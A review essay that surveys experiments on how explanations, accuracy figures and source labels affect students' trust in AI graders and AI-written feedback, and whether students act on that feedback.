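Conijn, Kahr and Snijders tested explanations of a real automated essay grader in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*. They based the explanations on what students said they wanted to know and on published guidelines for explaining AI. Compared with no explanation, neither a procedural explanation nor an accuracy statement changed students' trust or motivation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially its difference from the grade students had estimated for themselves.

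The 2023 experiment's results are mostly consistent with Kizilcec's, although they look like a failure to replicate. Disclosure made no significant difference in Kizilcec's experiment either when averaged over all 103 learners (p = 0.42), and the expectation gap was important in both studies. The results conflict only if the explanations in the 2023 experiment also failed to help disappointed students in particular, which an average over all students may not show.

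The two procedural explanations may also have had different effects because their content differed. Kizilcec's presented the adjustment as a cure for unfair marking, which Kizilcec suspects may be necessary to persuade people. Students who read a general explanation of essay scoring may learn a lot about the software but not why it is fair.

Any questionnaire about trust in graders partly measures satisfaction with the grade if students who do well say they trust the grader and students who do badly say they don't. *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, an experiment by Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues on 228 South Korean students, also found that students were less reluctant about AI grading when the outcome favoured them, as well as when they were unhappy with the existing system.

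The accuracy statement's failure is perhaps more surprising, because accuracy ought to be what a sceptical student wants to know about. A much larger experiment in a neighbouring field found the same thing. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, Lünich and Keller (2024) showed 1,047 German students a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no rules) for predicting whether a student would drop out. They randomly varied the complexity of the tree and the accuracy figure printed beneath it (95% or 65%).

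The accuracy figure students saw had no detectable effect on how fair they thought the predictions were, even though a tree that is 65% accurate is wrong about one student in three and one that is 95% accurate is wrong about one in 20. The estimated effect was −0.01 on a five-point scale, with a margin of about a quarter of a point either way, which rules out a substantial effect. Students did notice the figure, since those who saw 95% rated the tree's accuracy about half a point higher than those who saw 65%.

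Lünich and Keller point out that their participants faced no consequences if the model was wrong, which may have made the figure easy to ignore. Students may also find 65% hard to judge in isolation, because few of them know how often two lecturers agree on an essay. In the Melbourne choice experiment, students had something to compare the evidence of reliability with, and it did make a marking arrangement more attractive. Telling students that a grader agrees with a lecturer as often as a second lecturer would might be more useful than giving them a bare percentage.

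### Disclosing the accuracy of a GPT-4 grader

Orgill and colleagues recruited 155 students from an introductory programming course for non-specialists at a large American public university. The students earned a little extra credit for the activity, in which the GPT-4 grader marked their explanations of short pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned 81 students to the disclosure group and 74 to the control group. The course already used an automated grader that only marked answers right or wrong, while the GPT-4 grader also wrote feedback.

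The researchers aimed the disclosure at specific misconceptions. An earlier study they cite had found students who believed that such a grader only looked for keywords and that its developers had not used real student answers. The statement contradicted both beliefs. It also said that the graders were about as accurate as human graders but occasionally wrong, so students could reword an answer marked incorrect. Students then took a quiz on the statement, with several attempts to get the answers right. Beside each exercise, they saw how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how often it had been correct.

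The researchers aimed to test each grader on at least 20 answers and to keep its accuracy above 80%. Testing on 20 answers gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A grader that marked 17 of 20 correctly would score 85%, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

After the activity, students rated their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Disclosure group | Control group | p |
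|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Satisfied with the experience overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Would like the grader for exam preparation | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Would like the grader to mark exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Disclosure raised perceived accuracy by 0.31 points, about a third of a standard deviation, but it is hard to tell how much of this is trust. The researchers had told the treated students that the grader was accurate, quizzed them on it and repeated an accuracy figure at every exercise before asking whether the grading had been accurate. Students could have agreed because the disclosure convinced them, or because they remembered the answer and could easily see it was the one the researchers hoped for.

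The difference could also be due to chance. The survey compared the groups on nine items. If disclosure had no effect and the items were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The true probability is lower because answers to the items are correlated, and the groups differed on the item that disclosure most obviously targeted. Still, a p-value of 0.03 on one of nine items is modest evidence.

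Willingness to let the grader mark exams was about the same in both groups, though slightly lower in the disclosure group. Disclosure may not have raised it because both groups already leaned clearly towards accepting the grader, unlike most of the students in the surveys. Orgill and colleagues suggest that this course had made automated grading seem safe, because staff checked the software's exam marks and students could appeal to them. Students might therefore accept a grader they know to be imperfect if someone can correct its mistakes. Similarly, Garcia (2026) reports that transparency was the strongest predictor of trust in AI assessment, but that giving students more control compensated for low transparency.

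Several students in the experiment made their own distinction between practice and real grades. One who had read the disclosure wrote that the grader could be useful "but should not be relied upon". Complaints that the grader was too strict were about equally common with disclosure (26%) and without it (30%).

Both groups also received written feedback on every answer, which is close to giving reasons for the score. The experiment therefore tested only whether a general description of the grader adds anything to that feedback. It may add little, because students who can see what was wrong with their own answer need statistics about other people's answers less. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no group without feedback.

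The researchers gave both groups five questions before the activity and five similar ones after it, and found no significant difference in scores. The questions were mainly a check that the groups were comparable, and a single short activity was unlikely to improve anyone's code-reading much.

Six of the 53 treated students who left written comments described what the researchers labelled a bad feedback loop, compared with one of 44 in the control group. The advice to reword an answer marked wrong may have led some students to keep rephrasing incorrect answers. The difference could easily be due to chance with so few students, but a university that tells students its grader makes mistakes should probably also tell them when to stop rewording an answer.

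### Charts and descriptions of the mechanism

In *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, Hartmann and Hobert (2023) ran an experiment with 245 students at a German university, using ordinary principles of interface design instead of technical methods for explaining AI. Visual elements made the essay scoring easier to understand, even when they came with very little information, and this made it seem more trustworthy, although the look of a page doesn't affect how reliable the grader is. But visual elements and AI-specific information about how the scoring worked could interfere with each other when shown together, and in the worst case overload students.

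This partly supports Kizilcec's warning about too much disclosure, but the excess information was different in each experiment. Kizilcec's showed learners the raw grades behind their own result, while the German one gave technical information about AI. Together they don't establish that students want short explanations, because students might welcome a long comment on their essay and still not want to read a paragraph about neural networks.

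Technical information sometimes increases students' trust. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports that disclosing the mechanism of SHAP, one of the feature attribution methods in the Lesotho study, significantly increased learners' stated trust in essay scores from an LLM. The effect did not depend on their computational thinking, the skill of breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out.

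However, learners with mid-level computational thinking skills trusted the scoring most, and those with the weakest or strongest skills trusted it less. Perhaps the weakest could not follow how such a system worked, and the strongest knew enough to doubt it.

Telling students about a mechanism in the grader seems to be a procedural explanation, even when the mechanism is a technique for explaining individual scores. A student can be reassured that such a technique exists without learning anything about their own essay.

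### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What researchers varied | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | Procedural explanation; raw peer grades | How strongly disappointment was linked to trust | Average trust |
| Conijn and colleagues | Procedural explanation; accuracy statement | Nothing | Trust, motivation |
| Orgill and colleagues | Procedural explanation, quiz and accuracy statements together | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to accept exam grading, test scores |
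| Hartmann and Hobert | Visual elements; information about the AI | Understandability and, through it, trustworthiness | – |
| *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* | Description of an attribution method | Stated trust | – |
| Lünich and Keller | Accuracy figure; simplicity of the decision tree | Perceived fairness, slightly, with simpler trees | Perceived fairness, with a higher accuracy figure |

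Giving students accuracy figures changed their beliefs about the grader's accuracy, by about half a point on a five-point scale in Lünich and Keller's experiment and 0.31 points in Orgill and colleagues'. It did not change their judgements of fairness or their willingness to accept the grader in an exam. In Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour, the effect seems to have stopped at the belief, perhaps because accuracy was not students' main concern. The British focus groups suggest that students may care more about having an expert read their work.

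Understanding seems more closely tied to students' other attitudes than accuracy is. In Lünich and Keller's experiment, students who felt they understood the tree had a strong tendency to think it fair. But simplifying the tree from as many as five levels of rules to two increased that feeling of understanding only slightly. The link is also a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign a feeling of understanding, and students who like a system may be quicker to say that it makes sense.

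The comparison groups also differed. Kizilcec's learners heard about the software only if they got the explanation, whereas all of Orgill and colleagues' students knew that an AI was grading them. Kizilcec therefore measured the combined effect of disclosing the algorithm and explaining it, while Orgill and colleagues measured what an explanation adds once students already know.

The teams also differed in how much they learned about disappointed students. Kizilcec's evidence suggests that an explanation can help some people and put off others, leaving no effect on average. An explanation could therefore matter a great deal to students who are about to complain, even if a study finds no effect across the whole class. To detect this, researchers need to ask students what grade they expect before showing them the real one. This takes one extra question and should be standard in this kind of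 study.

### Randomising the reasons for a score

None of these experiments compared students who received a reason for their own score with otherwise identical students who did not. In the closest experiment, which used imaginary grades, Chai and colleagues asked 145 Chinese students to read descriptions of a university course in which either a teacher or an AI system graded their class performance. One group read that the grader provided "a note to explain the basis for giving that grade", and the other read that the grader gave no explanation.

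Students rated the process much fairer with the note. The figures for summative assessment are typical.

| Grader | No explanation | With a note | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 4.50 | 5.90 | 1.40 |
| Teacher | 3.97 | 5.87 | 1.90 |

The increase of 1.40 is about one standard deviation of all the ratings, far larger than any effect of the procedural explanations. The note raised the teacher's ratings even more than the AI's. Students thought the AI was fairer without the note, but rated the two about equally with it. The same happened when the researchers described formative assessment and when they described assessment of what students already know. Giving reasons may therefore be good practice for any grader, rather than specifically a way to reduce distrust of AI.

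But participants in Chai and colleagues' study judged graders from descriptions. They received no grades that could disappoint them, and they read no notes explaining a score, so they were free to imagine good notes. Real notes can be vague or wrong, or can give a student something specific to disagree with, as ChatGPT's comments did for some of the computer science students in North Carolina. The wording of the descriptions probably also enlarged the effect. Saying that a grader "does not provide any explanation" makes the omission sound like a fault, and most real students who received only a score would not have had this pointed out to them.

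*Automatic Feedback Generation for Short Answer Questions using Answer Diagnostic Graphs* (2025) compared real feedback on each student's own short answers with a general explanation of the correct answer. It found no significant difference in students' scores on a second attempt, with about 20 students in each group, and did not measure whether they trusted the grader.

Researchers have registered a more suitable design, though for teachers rather than students. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, K–12 teachers (kindergarten to the end of secondary school) grade short invented cases. They randomly receive no AI suggestion, an AI grade, or the same grade with details of the task and rubric and a brief rationale. In some cases the researchers also vary whether the AI's grade is accurate, to test whether a rationale helps teachers reject inaccurate grades or makes them accept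 more AI grades, accurate or not.

A version for students could use their own essays, tell everyone that the grader is an AI, and compare a bare score, a procedural explanation and a reason for the score. It would need far more people than Kizilcec had. If answers vary as much as they did in that experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.70-point rise among disappointed students requires about 45 of them in each group. About half of Kizilcec's students were disappointed, and at that rate the experiment would need 90 students per group, or 270 in all. Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find, so the true rise may well be smaller. If it is half as large, the experiment would need four times as many students, or more than 1,000.

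## Experiments that changed only the name on the feedback

Explaining a grader often changes its source label too, so researchers need to test the label separately. Some show people the same feedback, or feedback from the same source, and change only the name on it, so any difference in how people respond can't come from the words.

Ordinary comparisons of AI and human feedback can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content. A student who preferred the lecturer's comments might have liked the advice, or might have liked getting it from the lecturer. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) cites a review in which Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 such studies and found no significant overall difference in learning, with a lot of variation between studies.

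Researchers mostly use one of two designs. In a label-swap experiment, everyone reads feedback from a single source, but researchers randomly assign the name each person sees on it, so at least one group is told something false. Usually an AI writes the feedback and some people believe a human did, but in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), some computer science students believed their human tutor was an AI. In a disclosure experiment, each student rates some feedback without knowing its source, learns who wrote it, and rates it again. This requires no deception, and researchers can compare each student's two ratings. But students who rate a comment again just after learning that an AI wrote it can easily guess what the researchers are interested in.

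### Doubting the machine or missing the reader

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Education researchers use the term more loosely. *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to students who doubt that AI can give accurate or suitable feedback, whether or not they have seen it fail. The paper also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people expect too much of AI and trust it too far.

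A competing explanation, which fits the British focus groups, is that students value being read by a person, however accurate the machine is. Morris and Maes connect this idea to self-determination theory, in which feeling connected to others is one of the things that increases motivation. A human reader may provide that connection.

The two accounts make different predictions. If students doubt the machine's competence, an AI label should lower their ratings of the feedback's accuracy and usefulness, and good evidence of accuracy should partly restore those ratings. If they miss having a person read their work, the label should mostly lower ratings of sincerity and effort, and evidence of accuracy would not address their objection.

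### Ratings before and after disclosure

In *AI or Human?*, Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues (2024) had 457 students at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, evaluate AI and human feedback on their coursework before and after learning which was which. Once students knew, their ratings of the AI feedback fell and more of them preferred the human feedback. The pattern was similar across genders, levels and fields of study.

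EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024) reports that students saw no difference in quality or friendliness before they were told the source. They were also fairly poor at spotting the AI, with 274 of 457 (60%) guessing correctly, against the 50% expected by chance. They found AI feedback easier to recognise on coding projects than on short logical proofs. Many students gave the reason that "the AI doesn't know me as a person", which fits the second account well.

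Those who guessed wrong tended to rate the AI's feedback higher, and those who guessed right tended to prefer the human's. Beliefs about the source may have affected the blind ratings, but opinions of the feedback could also have affected the guesses. *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025) reports on 472 students who considered AI a significantly less credible provider. *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al.* (Glessmer, 2025), a blog post about the paper, explains that most students who did not know the source credited the better feedback to the teacher. A student may therefore like a comment first and then decide that a person wrote it.

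In *Feedback on Feedback*, a study of language learning by Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), students could not tell a language model's feedback from a teacher's, but they resisted the model's feedback when they knew it was automatic. In *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich, 2025), 90 students who did not know the sources rated the teacher's feedback as less fair than feedback from AI or from other students. If students see an advantage in human feedback, much of it seems to depend on their knowing that a human wrote it.

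### Feedback from a human and an AI together

Zhang and colleagues added a third kind of feedback, written jointly by a human and an AI. They recruited 91 psychology students on two statistics courses at a British university and analysed the answers of 82. Each student saw three comments on their own weekly assignment. A teaching assistant wrote one, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another. For the third, the researchers gave Claude the assistant's comment and told it to improve the text if necessary, which it did every time.

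Students rated all three comments on five-point scales, tried to identify the source of each, were told the sources and rated the comments again. Usefulness meant how relevant, informative and applicable a comment was. Objectivity meant how precise, fair and factual it was, and genuineness meant how authentic and sincere it was.

| Average rating, before → after disclosure | AI | Joint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
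| Usefulness | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.03 → 3.99 | 3.17 → 3.25 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 → 4.01 | 4.07 → 4.08 | 3.31 → 3.39 |
| Genuineness | 4.11 → 3.67 | 3.82 → 3.84 | 3.19 → 3.32 |
| Credibility of the provider (after only) | 3.28 | 4.04 | 4.18 |

Of these changes, only the 0.44-point fall in the rated genuineness of the AI's feedback was statistically significant. Ratings of jointly produced feedback held steady throughout. After disclosure, students still rated the AI's feedback well above the assistants' for usefulness and objectivity, perhaps because each assistant had about 30 students' work to mark.

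The gap in credibility was much larger. Students rated how trustworthy, reliable and ethical each provider was, and they rated the human far above the AI (d = 1.21). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and values around 0.8 are conventionally considered large. Students also rated the joint provider well above the AI (d = 1.02) and about level with the human. So they considered the AI less credible than the human, even though they preferred its comments.

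Students who lowered their ratings after learning who wrote the comment did not obviously make a mistake, though researchers usually call this a bias. The text stayed the same, but a student who can't check statistical advice may reasonably treat its source as evidence of whether it is right. The case is clearer for genuineness, because "sincere" may be the wrong word for a language model's output, and a student who stops calling it sincere on learning the source may be correcting an error. The ratings in which bias would matter most, usefulness and objectivity, hardly changed.

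Students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gave the "co-produced" label roughly the credibility of a human, but they may have thought it meant that a person had approved the final comment, when in fact a person wrote the comment first and the AI rewrote it. When a university promises human review, it usually means that the AI drafts and a lecturer checks. Students might also give the label this much credibility when the human did very little.

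In *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) compared students' opinions of feedback with its quality. The AI's feedback was about as good as the human's, but students' ratings varied with how credible they thought the provider was.

### One message under two names

Label-swap experiments avoid asking anyone to rate the same thing twice. Mertens and colleagues (2025) randomly labelled AI-written feedback messages as coming from AI or a teacher and showed them to teachers. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers rated the AI-labelled version as less credible, useful and fair, and that 73% preferred the message labelled as a teacher's. About half would have done so if the label made no difference. This is strong evidence that the label matters to teachers, but weaker evidence about students. Jacobsen and colleagues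 suggest that people may treat humans as their own group and AI as an outside one, and teachers may also favour their own profession.

In Ruwe and Kuklick's *Quality counts?* (2025), 173 university students judged feedback labelled as coming from an educator or a language model. Some of it only evaluated the performance and gave a definition, while the better feedback also included worked examples and references to the text. Students preferred the better feedback under either label, but they trusted the provider less when they believed it was a language model. The better feedback resembles an explanation of a score in that both refer to the text, so a good explanation may still be worth giving under an AI label even if students still trust the provider less.

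*Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* comes closest to testing the two accounts against each other. In it, 282 American college students read the same message, labeled as written by either an AI system or a human instructor. Those who saw the human label found the message more useful, more personally relevant and easier to act on. They also thought the provider had invested more in them. Statistically, this perceived investment accounted for the differences in usefulness and ease of use, while students' views of AI's competence did not.

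This favours the idea that students miss having a person read their work. But only the labels were assigned at random, and students themselves reported how much effort they thought had gone into the feedback. A student who finds a comment useful might conclude that its author put effort into it, in which case perceived effort would be a result of usefulness, not its cause. A stronger test would vary the stated effort, for example by telling some students that the lecturer spent 20 minutes on their essay and others that it took two.

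*AI and learning*, in the University of Vienna's magazine *Rudolphina*, suggests that students who fear a bad assessment from a person may accept AI feedback more readily. But the 282 students did not report feeling significantly more judged when the feedback was labelled as human, and Morris and Maes found no such difference either. The fear is presumably strongest when students know the person grading them, which was not the case in either study.

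The label's effect on behaviour is much less consistent than its effect on ratings. The 282 students did not engage significantly more with the revision task under the human label. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, 52 advanced learners of Chinese read identical AI feedback labelled as coming from either a teacher or AI. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but the AI-label group revised more (p = .017). Long before language models, Lipnevich and Smith found that detailed feedback improved college students' essays whether students thought it came from an instructor or a computer.

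### When people do not believe the label

Label-swap experiments work only if people believe the label. In an experiment with 148 adults learning to write programs that draw pictures, Morris and Maes checked whether people believed it. The participants were recruited online, had an average age of 37, and received $16 for about an hour's work. They submitted code at four points in a tutorial and got comments each time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from one set of instructions, so the comments differed only because people's code did.

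Chance placed each person in one of three groups:

- 49 people received comments labelled as AI after five seconds.
- 49 people received comments labelled as AI after 60 seconds.
- 50 people received comments after 60 seconds with a label that attributed them to a human teaching assistant.

People expect a human to take longer than an AI, so the middle group received slow feedback labeled as AI. Without that group, the experiment would compare instant AI feedback with slow human feedback, and the wait could cause any difference. With it, the two slow groups differ only in the label, and the two AI groups differ only in the wait.

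The main analysis excluded people who did not believe the human label on their feedback. The 27 people left in the human-label group spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds in the delayed AI group (d = 0.61, p = .013). Their programs were not significantly longer or more complex, and they did not find the comments significantly more helpful.

The p-value of .013 misses the threshold of .01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance. They had divided the usual .05 by five because they measured five kinds of behaviour. This correction is somewhat harsh because some of the outcomes overlap, such as time on the task and time with the tutorial window in use. Only one result in the planned comparisons passed. The delayed AI group wrote more complex programs than the instant AI group (d = 0.55, p = .008), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think.

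Of the 50 people whose feedback was labelled as human, 23 (46%) did not believe the label. These 23 wrote shorter and less complex programs than the delayed AI group and spent less time on the task. They were more likely to say they had skimmed the comments (26%, compared with 7–10% in the other groups). One wrote that the feedback "was pretty clearly from an AI". Morris and Maes suggest that these people felt deceived and put in less effort, whereas an honest AI label does not imply a relationship that could turn out to be false.

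### Why leaving out the disbelievers weakens the result

The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not whether people believed them. After they removed 23 people from the human-label group for doubting their label, that group contained only believers, while the AI groups still contained everyone, including people who would have doubted a human label.

Suppose half of all people are enthusiastic and spend 16 minutes on each part, while the other half are suspicious and spend 10. Suppose also that the label has no effect. The AI group will average 13 minutes. If the researchers drop the suspicious half of the human-label group, the rest will average 16, and the human label will appear to add three minutes.

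Morris and Maes compared believers and disbelievers on coding experience, age, sex, use of AI and attitudes towards AI and human assistants, and found no significant differences. This is reassuring, but groups of 27 and 23 are too small to reveal moderate differences, and the checks did not cover general suspicion or patience. They also asked about belief only at the end, so low effort could have come before the disbelief. Someone who was bored by the tutorial may have been more willing to say that the assistant was fake.

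The safest comparison keeps all 50 people in their randomly assigned groups. Averaging the effects for believers and disbelievers, weighted by the number of people in each, gives a rough estimate of that comparison's result.

| Difference from the delayed AI group (d) | 27 believers | 23 disbelievers | All 50, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | +0.61 | −0.70 | 0.0 |
| Time with the tutorial in use | +0.56 | −0.68 | 0.0 |
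| Length of program | +0.33 | −0.82 | −0.2 |
| Complexity of program | +0.22 | −0.77 | −0.2 |

With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the last column is around ±0.4, so the human label itself had no detectable benefit. It may have encouraged those who believed it and discouraged those who didn't by similar amounts, or it may have had no effect, with keen participants being more likely to believe it than reluctant ones.

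How poor the disbelievers' results look depends partly on which AI group they are compared with. Real AI feedback usually arrives immediately, and the instant AI group wrote simpler programs than the delayed one. The complexity of the disbelievers' programs would be only about 0.2 lower than the instant group's.

### Telling students or keeping quiet

Students tend to rate feedback lower if the lecturer tells them that AI drafted the comments. If the lecturer says nothing, some students will probably suspect it anyway, and they may respond worse than if they had known from the start.

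Disclosure looks like the better choice on this evidence. It did little harm among Zhang and colleagues' students, who still found the AI's feedback useful. In the label-swap experiment with 282 students, ratings were lower but students did not revise less. Concealment helped only the people who believed the label, and they may have been keener to begin with. According to Glessmer, Nazaretsky and colleagues also conclude that teachers should be open about using AI, even though students rate the feedback more highly when they don't know.

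The case for disclosure would be weaker if far fewer students noticed the concealment. Morris and Maes expect people to believe a human label more readily in a classroom with an assistant they know. Their participants may have been unusually familiar with AI, and had answered questions about it a day or two earlier. Students are also not very good at recognising AI writing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 32 of 82 students picked out the AI's comment from three, and about 27 would have done so by guessing. The 46% may therefore reflect general suspicion more than skill at detection, and students could also suspect lecturers who write every word themselves.

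A truthful label that credits both the AI and the instructor might avoid the dilemma. Morris and Maes propose testing a phrase such as "AI-assisted feedback reviewed by your instructor", and jointly produced feedback did well with Zhang and colleagues' students. But students who learn that the instructor reviewed the feedback by clicking "approve" on 200 comments might react much like the disbelievers. It is also unclear how specific the label should be. Students in the trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) knew that their teaching assistants used an AI tool, but not which comments it had suggested. The trial did not test labels on individual comments.

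### Labels on grades

Nearly all of these experiments used comments on practice work. When a grade counts, students might care more about whether it is accurate and less about whether anyone meant it kindly.

The little evidence on grades is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Abendschein and colleagues (2024) in which people thought a fictional AI grader was competent and trustworthy but still rated it below human graders who gave identical feedback. In the study by Chai and colleagues, however, students thought an AI described as giving no explanation was fairer than a teacher who gave none, perhaps because they expected a machine to have no favourites. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in Greece that did test labels on marks, but its participants were teachers who had to decide whether to correct the marks.

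Like explanations, labels saying who graded the work may matter mainly to disappointed students. A student who expected a 9 and got a 6 might blame the software if the label names an AI, but accept the same 6 from a lecturer.

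## Whether students act on the feedback

Students can follow feedback despite disliking its AI label, or praise feedback and never return to their essay. Experiments on explanations and labels mostly record ratings. If ratings don't predict whether students act on feedback, a university could gain its students' trust without improving their work, or the reverse.

The student-feedback interaction model, which Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith revised in 2022, describes the steps between reading a comment and using it. As Jacobsen and colleagues summarise it, students first judge whether the feedback is fair and useful, then react emotionally, become more or less willing to improve, and finally act.

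The student who wrote the essay on free buses might agree that "Everyone I know would take the bus" is weak evidence but be annoyed at getting 6 instead of 9. The student might still decide to look for passenger figures, and then either find them or run out of time. The model resembles Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour, but it adds a separate step for emotion. A student who fully accepts a comment may still be too discouraged to use it.

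### How researchers measure uptake

| Measure | How researchers get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coded revisions | People compare two drafts and count the suggestions the student carried out | Whether the student understood why the change helped |
| Log data | Software records edits or time spent | Whether the time or the edits did any good |
| Later scores | Someone grades the revised draft or a new task | Which comment, if any, caused the improvement |

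The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In Morris and Maes's experiment, people who believed a human was reading their code spent more time on it, but their programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

*Nonengagement and unsuccessful engagement with feedback in lower secondary education* separates pupils who don't revise from those who revise without improving. The researchers gave 937 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 automated feedback on a writing task and asked them to revise. A fifth changed nothing. Hendrick, in *Is Written Feedback a Waste of Time?*, adds that 47% of those who did revise failed to improve, which would mean that about 42% of all pupils improved. But he also says that about two thirds of all pupils got no benefit, which fits only if the 47% is a share of all pupils. Either way, fewer than half improved, and counting only revisions would have made the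 feedback look much more successful.

### Trainee teachers who did not know who wrote the comments

Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether ratings predict revisions. They gave 273 trainee teachers at a German university the same badly written goal for a maths lesson, that pupils should be able to recognise a right-angled triangle and understand Pythagoras's theorem. The goal lacked a verb for something pupils would do, described the teaching instead of the learning, and combined several goals in one sentence.

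Each participant read one of 30 comments on this goal, chosen at random. Experts such as professors and schoolteachers wrote ten, students near the end of the same kind of degree wrote ten, and GPT-4 wrote ten, all from the same instructions. The participants guessed who had written their comment, rated it, and then rewrote the goal. The comments were like explanations of a score, but without the score, since they identified faults in a particular piece of work.

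Participants correctly identified the source of only 46% of the fellow students' comments, 40% of the experts' and 36% of GPT-4's, when random guessing would get about 33%. They tended to attribute longer comments to experts. Still, their ratings were related to who they thought had written the comment. Among the 85 people who read a GPT-4 comment, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated it 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who correctly named the AI. Those who thought an expert had written it rated it about 1 point higher than those who named the AI, though this difference fell just short of significance.

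The revisions showed a different pattern.

| Who wrote the comment | Faults identified per comment | Faults corrected per comment | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 52% |
| Expert | 2.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Fellow student | 1.2 | 0.5 | 42% |

Two trained raters had scored the comments for quality, including whether they gave specific suggestions and explained them. In a statistical model that included this score, only the score predicted how many suggestions participants carried out. Who actually wrote the comments made no significant difference, so GPT-4's 52% is better evidence that people act on good comments than that they act on AI comments in particular. The participants' ratings of the feedback did not predict their revisions either.

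Jacobsen and colleagues then separated the tone of the comments from their teaching content. Comments with a more positive tone were rated fairer and more useful but did not lead to more corrections. Comments with more instructional content got higher ratings and led to more corrections. A university that chose between two graders based on student preference could therefore end up with the friendlier one, even if the other led to better revisions.

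These results seem to contradict the interaction model, in which judgements of fairness and usefulness lead to action. But the experiment largely removed the steps between judgement and action. The researchers told participants to follow the suggestions instead of their own ideas, and kept the comment on screen while they worked. Someone who thought the comment unfair was still supposed to follow it, whereas a student with a disappointing essay can close the window. Participants also had less reason to be upset, because they were rewriting an ungraded text that someone else had supplied. The analysis covered only 160 people, and their results could not vary much because each had at most three faults to correct.

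The experiment is therefore better evidence about which advice people use once they start revising than about whether they start. Even when explicitly told to follow the comments, participants corrected only about half of the faults they had just read about.

### Pupils who change nothing

In a study of school pupils, about half did not change a single character of their writing after receiving AI feedback. The study, *Feedback from Generative AI* (Jansen, Horbach and Meyer, 2025), used an educational technology company's records, covering 14,236 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 655 writing tasks set by their own teachers. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026) gives the exact figure as 6,889 pupils, or 48%, and names the company's platform as the German tool FelloFish.

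The share was similar across grades, types of task and characteristics of the feedback. The last result is compatible with Jacobsen and colleagues' finding that feedback quality matters, because the two studies concern different decisions. A comment's content may affect which suggestions a pupil uses, but it can have little effect on a pupil who has already decided not to revise.

Keystroke records can't show why pupils didn't revise their texts. Some may have thought the text was good enough, run out of lesson time, or learned something they used in their next piece of work. The data also included no comparison group that received teachers' comments. In earlier research that Jansen and colleagues cite, between 20% and 71% of students made no revisions after feedback, so 48% is not unusual.

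AI feedback can still be better than no feedback. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, 459 older secondary pupils learning English wrote an argumentative essay. One group revised it with comments from GPT-3.5 and the other without feedback. The comments led to more revision, higher motivation and more positive emotions.

The opinion article *Stop perfecting the feedback* attributes pupils' failure to act on feedback more to how lessons use it than to the feedback itself. Pupils also ignored comments from older software and from human teachers when nothing in the lesson required them to respond. The article recommends that pupils revise alone with the AI's comments, discuss them with a partner and then the whole class, and revise again. This is plausible, but the article doesn't test it.

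Students may also act on only the easy parts of the feedback. The article cites a comparison by Yu and Xie in which high school students took up 86% of the AI's feedback on surface features such as grammar but only 32% of its feedback on meaning. The student with the bus essay might fix a comma in seconds and leave the weak evidence alone, even though the evidence lost them more marks.

Students may not act on all of the AI's comments, even when an instructor has checked them. In *How Do Biology Undergraduates Use AI-enabled Feedback to Revise Scientific Writing?*, an instructor reviewed and edited the comments before two teams of students received them, and each team still addressed only about half. Two teams are too few to show how typical this is.

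### Students who ask an AI for feedback themselves

Trust might matter more earlier, when students decide whether to seek feedback at all. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) describes a survey of 6,960 students, which Michael Henderson led at four Australian universities, according to FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*. Half of the students had asked generative AI for feedback. Those who hadn't mostly cited doubts about its quality and trustworthiness, although many hadn't realised they could use it this way.

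The students who had used AI feedback found both it and teacher feedback helpful, but trusted their teachers considerably more. They valued the AI because it was quick, always available, easier to understand and less negative, and because asking it felt less personally risky. These students relied on a source they trusted less, which fits the distinction Pal and colleagues draw between trust and reliance. Many of them seem to have used AI feedback because it was convenient, while distrust stopped other students from using it.

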